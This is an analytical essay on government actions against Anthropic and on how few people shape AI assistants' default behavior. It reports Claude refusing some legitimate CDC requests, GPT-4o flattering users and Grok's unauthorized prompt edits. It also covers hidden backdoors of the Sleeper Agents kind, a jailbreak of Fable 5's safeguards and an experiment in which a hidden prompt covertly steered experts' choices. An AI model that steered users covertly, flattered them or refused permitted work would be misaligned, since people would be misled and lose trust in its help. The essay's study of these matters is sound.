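Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

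This worry arose partly because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

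Users of the Claude app have good reason to worry about such changes, because Anthropic can edit the prompt, filters or model at any time. But Anthropic said in sworn statements, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter Claude Gov after delivering it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. To change Claude Gov, Anthropic had to train a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before the Pentagon approved it.

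The Pentagon therefore had stronger protection than a developer gets from version pinning, because it also decided when to update.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future version.

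This argument is more serious, because testing can miss behavior that appears only under certain conditions, as *Sleeper Agents* showed. But it applies to every company that trains models. Even a buyer who runs open weights depends on whoever trained them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and Lin concluded that the government's only objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company. Federal purchasing rules let agencies ask a vendor about its prompts and training, but the answers are of limited use if the agency doesn't trust the vendor.

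A model can also fail a customer without anyone changing it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court later raised a similar concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Testing before deployment should catch many of these refusals, though probably not all.

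### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws: Section 3252, a procurement law from 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
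| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No; the dissenting judge did not decide |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | No; any error was harmless |
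| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The record also gave reason to doubt that officials believed their own warnings. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign that anyone had. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

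In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act much more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, which requires no bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

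Anthropic had told the court that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is the government's best argument, and it applies to any customer who pins a model, because a fixed version protects them from the vendor's changes only until they need a newer one.

The majority's definition is troubling because it could cover almost any software company, since they all control how their products work. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe deceptive and subversive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes Henderson's warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.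 Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. It awarded the company part of a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the usage restrictions had also been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons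 the risk had grown.

Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it doesn't explain as well why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no law allowed this. The California case included that order, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 act, so the two courts were judging somewhat different conduct.

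On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when that article appeared on November 20. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

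### The order that took Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 PM Eastern time on June 12, 2026, a few days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The Monexus' *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After US Export-Control Order* (2026) reported a 90-minute deadline.

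Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. It had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. Customers who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not a copy of its weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented and legally doubtful use of the law because it covered people who merely used a model.

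The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so the public knows its reasons mainly from Anthropic. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the company's account, officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A model that helps criminals break into computers could do serious harm, but outsiders can't tell without the evidence whether this jailbreak was bad enough to justify the order.

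The Commerce Department later authorized the models' release to specific trusted partners. It ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

Customers lost less than GPT-4o's users had. Fable 5 was only a few days old, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. But customers got far less notice than companies usually give before retiring a model. Pinning a version would not have helped, because a pinned version works only while the company is allowed to run it.

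### The case for this power, and the case against it

Security is the most obvious reason to let a government withdraw a model. A company loses money when it takes a popular product offline, so it may be slow to act on a danger. Officials may also know of threats that the company doesn't.

The other main reason is accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide what happens to the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government, and argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

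Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the accountability argument is a better reason to buy from another vendor than to impose the designation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeals hearing that the government could simply not buy the model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A government that can impose such losses can pressure any AI company whose policies it dislikes.

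Such a power also makes retaliation easier. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer. There is no public evidence that the June order was retaliation, but the administration issued it while fighting Anthropic in court, and suspicion is hard to dispel because the government hasn't given its reasons. The public isn't allowed to read the order, so voters can't hold officials to account for it.

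Advance notice also helps a government avoid mistakes. The Pentagon's original case rested on the belief that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and Lin found that the company could readily have corrected this if officials had asked before acting. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic could respond afterward because the Pentagon needed to move quickly. That is reasonable in a real emergency, but the Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude, so it could probably have waited a few days for Anthropic's answer.

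After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could still let officials take a dangerous model offline within hours if it then required them to defend the order before a judge and publish their reasons, except for details that would help attackers.

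## What the cases have in common, and whether they show concentrated authorship

The Commerce Department forced one of the eleven changes listed here. Companies or their employees made the other ten without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

| Incident | Who decided | Layer | Time to take effect | Announced? | Who noticed | Time to reversal | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
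| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | One employee, according to xAI | System prompt | Unknown | No | An X user | Same day as the user's post | None |
| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | OpenAI, despite testers' doubts | Weights | About two days | Only as "subtle changes" | Users | About five days | Sycophancy tests, fuller release notes |
| Grok brings up "white genocide", May 2025 | Someone acting without approval | Prompt of the bot on X | Hours at most | No | X users, a reporter | Hours | Review of edits, monitoring, published prompts (apparently not updated after December 2025) |
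| Grok told not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, July 6, 2025 | xAI, after Musk's complaints | System prompt | A day or two at most | Yes, on GitHub | Reporters, users | Two days, but restored a week later | None |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 8, 2025 | Nobody on purpose, according to xAI | Code that adds text to the prompt | Hours | No | X users, xAI | 16 hours | Extra checks before release |
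| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | OpenAI | Choice of model | Same day | Yes, that day | Users | Five days, for paying users | Transition periods for some later models |
| Faults in Claude, August 2025 | Nobody on purpose | Serving software | At once for a few users, 24 days to become common | No | Users | Up to 44 days | More sensitive tests |
| Sensitive ChatGPT messages rerouted, September 2025 | OpenAI | Router | Unknown | In general terms | Users | Never | A label on some replies |
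| GPT-5.2 reasons for less time, January 2026 | OpenAI, partly by mistake | Model settings | Same day | 25 days later | Unknown | 25 days, for one level | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 2026 | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Access to the models | Hours | Yes | All their users | 18 days | None |
| Claude gets voting rules, October 2026 | Anthropic | System prompt | Unknown | In the published prompt | Readers of that prompt | Partly loosened after 10 days | None |

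The argument from such cases to concentrated authorship has four premises:

1. Few people can change a model's default behavior.
2. A change reaches everyone at once.
3. Default behavior affects what people think or do.
4. Nobody outside the company has to consent.

The premises about numbers, reach and consent are enough to establish concentrated authorship. The premise about influence is the reason to care about it, because it would hardly matter who wrote the defaults if people ignored what assistants told them.

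### Numbers, reach and consent

At most two of the eleven changes, the Grok edits of February and May 2025, are known to be the work of one person acting alone, and the only evidence for this is xAI's own account. Musk may have ordered the July 6 edit, in which case one person decided and others carried it out. Several teams at OpenAI produced the update that made its model flatter users. Three changes were at least partly accidents, so nobody chose the behavior that users got.

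The evidence that a single company can act alone is much stronger, since ten of the changes were made that way. Only three companies appear in the table, but it covers the best-documented incidents rather than a sample of all assistants, so it can't show whether the industry has too few companies.

Most of the changes did not reach everyone at once. The May edit applied to the Grok bot on X, the routing applied to messages that OpenAI's software classed as sensitive, and the first Claude fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests for one model. The GPT-4o update had the widest reach, getting to most ChatGPT users within days, and many people had worked on and approved it. The May edit to Grok probably had a much smaller audience.

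The premise about consent holds for ordinary users in all ten company changes. But a customer can sometimes get a veto. The Pentagon, for example, tested and approved each new version of Claude Gov before using it. EU consumers have a right to be told about many changes, and sometimes to cancel, but they can't block them.

### Whether defaults change what people think or do

The incidents are weak evidence that defaults influence people. Reporters recorded what Grok wrote on May 14, but nobody measured whether this changed what readers believed about South Africa. The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern its effect on a few people in crisis, not on the average user.

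An experiment Anthropic published in October 2026 provides more direct evidence. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about such work, that an agent writes the code while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 analysts who specialize in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.8.

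The analysts studied data from a fictional farming cooperative that sold its members an advisory service, and had to recommend whether to expand the service or close it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) adds that the service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent to be worth expanding, and that the cooperative's board had not defined productivity. On the way to a recommendation, the analysts faced four choices, each with two defensible options:

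- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare members and non-members of the program directly, with statistical adjustments, or to compare how each group changed over time
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the cooperative's whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

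For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. A hidden system prompt told the agent to raise that option and make the best honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to invent data or hide results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. Another coin flip decided whether it would favor expanding or closing the service.

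The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. So about 86 percent picked an option when the agent favored it and about 14 percent when the agent favored the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 83, according to 凤凰网). Analysts followed the agent most often on how to measure productivity (92 percent) and least often on which farms to cover (81 percent).

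Stating a preference first only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst did so before the agent gave its own preference. The analysts switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent of the time when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favored expansion, 54 percent recommended it, compared with 36 percent of the others, but the effect was not statistically significant. However, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or close, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is repeated, an assistant could lead people to a conclusion without arguing for it.

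When the analysts explained their choices afterward, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that someone had told the agent which side to take, according to the German AI news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The 86 percent figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. They also used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistics but not the field. KIberblick notes that almost a third of the analysts had at most two years of analysis experience, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

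Following the agent may also have been reasonable, since both options were defensible and the agent was good at the work. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and six of them made errors that invalidated their results, compared with three of the 50 who used Claude. The two groups may have differed in skill, because the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

The crop-yield result may not apply to politics. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, found it unsurprising but called the task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. Lasser, who studies complex social systems at the University of Graz, suspects that people are easier to sway when a task matters less to them and when the agent's bias is close to their own. If so, an analyst who accepts Claude's way of weighting farms might still reject its opinion on abortion.

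Other research suggests that the basic effect is not limited to Claude. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an AI that made recommendations with one that helped users weigh hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. Those who got recommendations settled for weaker evidence and made a different mix of errors, although they performed equally well overall. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The effect can also occur without AI. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, real estate agents relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly credited their professional judgment.

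Unlike a misleading asking price, a widely used assistant can push a great many people the same way. Suppose 1,000 analysts would have split evenly on a choice. If each has a different adviser with a randomly chosen lean, the leans cancel out and the analysts still split roughly 500 to 500. If they all use one assistant as persuasive as the one in the experiment, about 860 will choose the same option.

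This can happen even if nobody deliberately biases the model. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The company that trained the model may never have considered how much weight to give farms, but the model still consistently favors certain options.

### Power to edit and power to get a result

People who can change a model can't always make it do what they want. Matthew Guzdial, the University of Alberta researcher, told 404 Media that it is "not actually easy" to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly. Grok, for example, had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer. When xAI edited Grok's prompt in mid-2025, about a third of the answers in the New York Times test moved to the left.

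*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) analyzes 17,930 turns from a trial in which GPT-4o guided people through questions about their careers, and shows how selectively a model can follow its prompt. The model obeyed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of replies. But it praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never followed an instruction to challenge them gently. Participants ended up less committed to their career plans than people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The model had kept pressing hesitant participants to decide, and those it pressed most had the most doubts. So the designers did not get all the behavior they had asked for, but the model's behavior may well have affected people.

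In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a biased prompt changed how two coding agents designed their analyses but had little effect on their verdicts. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for one agent and from 3 to 4 for the other, which could easily be chance. The farming experiment may have turned out differently because the board's threshold was so narrow that a small change in method could alter the recommendation.

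Guzdial made an exception for system prompts, which he thought could force Grok to say something. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, likewise told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" a chatbot's responses. The May edit supports both views, though it was too crude to be a good example of skillful control.

An editor can also try again, as xAI did in July 2025, when later prompt edits undid a leftward shift caused by an earlier one. Someone who can read the answers and edit the prompt the same afternoon doesn't need to predict the effect of each change. Changes to the weights are harder to correct this way because each attempt takes longer and can have side effects.

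The objection does limit what one can claim about intentions, as with GPT-4o's flattery. But users still got the flattery, so imprecise control does not protect them.

### Public pressure, rival products and custom instructions

Five of the ten company changes, including the most notorious ones, ended within about a week. That is a check on companies, and it works faster than any regulator could. But in four of those five cases, the company said it had never wanted the behavior. In the fifth, the removal of GPT-4o, paying customers were threatening to leave.

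Public pressure achieved much less when a company wanted to keep a change. xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line a week after removing it. OpenAI kept its safety routing and retired GPT-4o six months after bringing it back. Even a quick reversal comes after people have used the changed model. The flattering GPT-4o was available for several days to a user base larger than the population of the United States.

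Users can also switch to another assistant or tell theirs to behave differently. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests giving a coding agent a file of standing instructions to point out each judgment call and explain why an analyst might choose differently. This is sensible and takes almost no effort, but most people leave defaults alone, which gives defaults much of their power. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment could have asked for the other side at any time, but according to KIberblick, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives for 39 percent of the decisions.

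Some changes also override what the user asked for. OpenAI's router sent messages to another model even when a subscriber had chosen GPT-4o. People who read Grok's replies under other people's posts on X had no settings to adjust. And users have no reason to switch products over a change they don't notice.

### Weak control or strong authorship

The February and May edits to Grok's prompt suggest that xAI had poor control of its product, rather than that a few people firmly controlled what it said. An employee could add a line to the prompt without approval, and an unknown number of others may have been able to do the same. If so, the power to change Grok was spread more widely than xAI intended.

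But any of those people could act alone, which is one thing concentrated authorship can mean. If 40 engineers can each edit a prompt without asking anyone, then on any given night one of them can decide what millions of users will read.

Fixing weak control can concentrate authorship further in a company's owner. Requiring a second approval would stop those 40 engineers from acting alone, but not an owner who appoints the reviewers, so the owner's share of the authorship would grow. The unauthorized edits are therefore poor evidence about how much power company leaders have. The July 2025 edits, which xAI never disowned, are more relevant.

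### The changes that nobody noticed

Outsiders mostly learn of an unannounced change when the model's answers become strange, so the known cases are likely to be the clumsy ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies make 10 crude changes and 100 subtle ones, and outsiders catch 90 percent of the crude ones but only 5 percent of the subtle ones. The public would then hear about 9 crude changes and 5 subtle ones. Almost two-thirds of the known cases would be crude, although crude changes make up only about a tenth of the total.

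This also affects the record of reversals. A company faces pressure only over changes that someone has found, so the quick reversals of 2025 are weak evidence of how long a subtle change would last.

None of the 50 analysts in the farming experiment suspected a subtle lean, which gives a rough idea of how rarely people notice one. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. At that upper limit, 600,000 of an assistant's 10 million users would suspect a lean, so it might not stay entirely secret. But their complaints would be mixed up with those of people who mistake ordinary variation for a change. Confirming the suspicion would require comparing many conversations with those of an earlier version or a different model.

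Subtle changes may be common and harmless, or they may be rare, so this gap is not a reason to assume manipulation. Dated prompts, such as those Anthropic publishes, and automated monitoring of APIs have both revealed changes that outsiders might otherwise have missed. But neither covers the text that companies don't publish or most of what happens inside chat apps, so the number of subtle changes there is unknown.

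### What commentators conclude

In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a January 2026 essay about Claude's Constitution, the political scientist Andy Hall draws one of the strongest conclusions. He finds the document thoughtful but argues that it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it with no outside check. He calls this "enlightened absolutism, written down". His argument is about a company's power, not one employee's, and the ten changes made by companies support it well. It doesn't depend on Anthropic using that power badly.

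Lasser reaches a similar conclusion from the farming experiment. She sees possible benefits in openly steering an organization's AI agents, and imagines citizens voting on parts of a government's system prompt. But training can build the same leanings into a model, where they are much harder to see, and she writes that this gives companies a power "that no entity that was not democratically elected should have". The experiment supports her concern about influence, but it tested a prompt rather than training, and its question had little political content.

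*Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, an article by computer scientists in The News Minute, treats the May edit as proof that people can deliberately abuse the techniques for making AI safe. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* praises Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon but objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO", an objection that applies equally when one likes the CEO's decisions.

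Guzdial doubts that a company can control a model as precisely as these writers fear. Mowshowitz wants Claude's constitution to stay easy to amend for now, and points out that "public debate has barely begun". This is compatible with much of Hall's criticism, because a document can be easy to amend even if someone outside the company has to agree to the changes.

Choosing that outsider is difficult. An essay in Lawfare describes an AI constitution as "an operative control mechanism" and predicts that it will attract governments that want models to express certain values and perspectives. Giving a government a veto would end a company's sole authorship, but the government could use the veto to protect its own politics from criticism.
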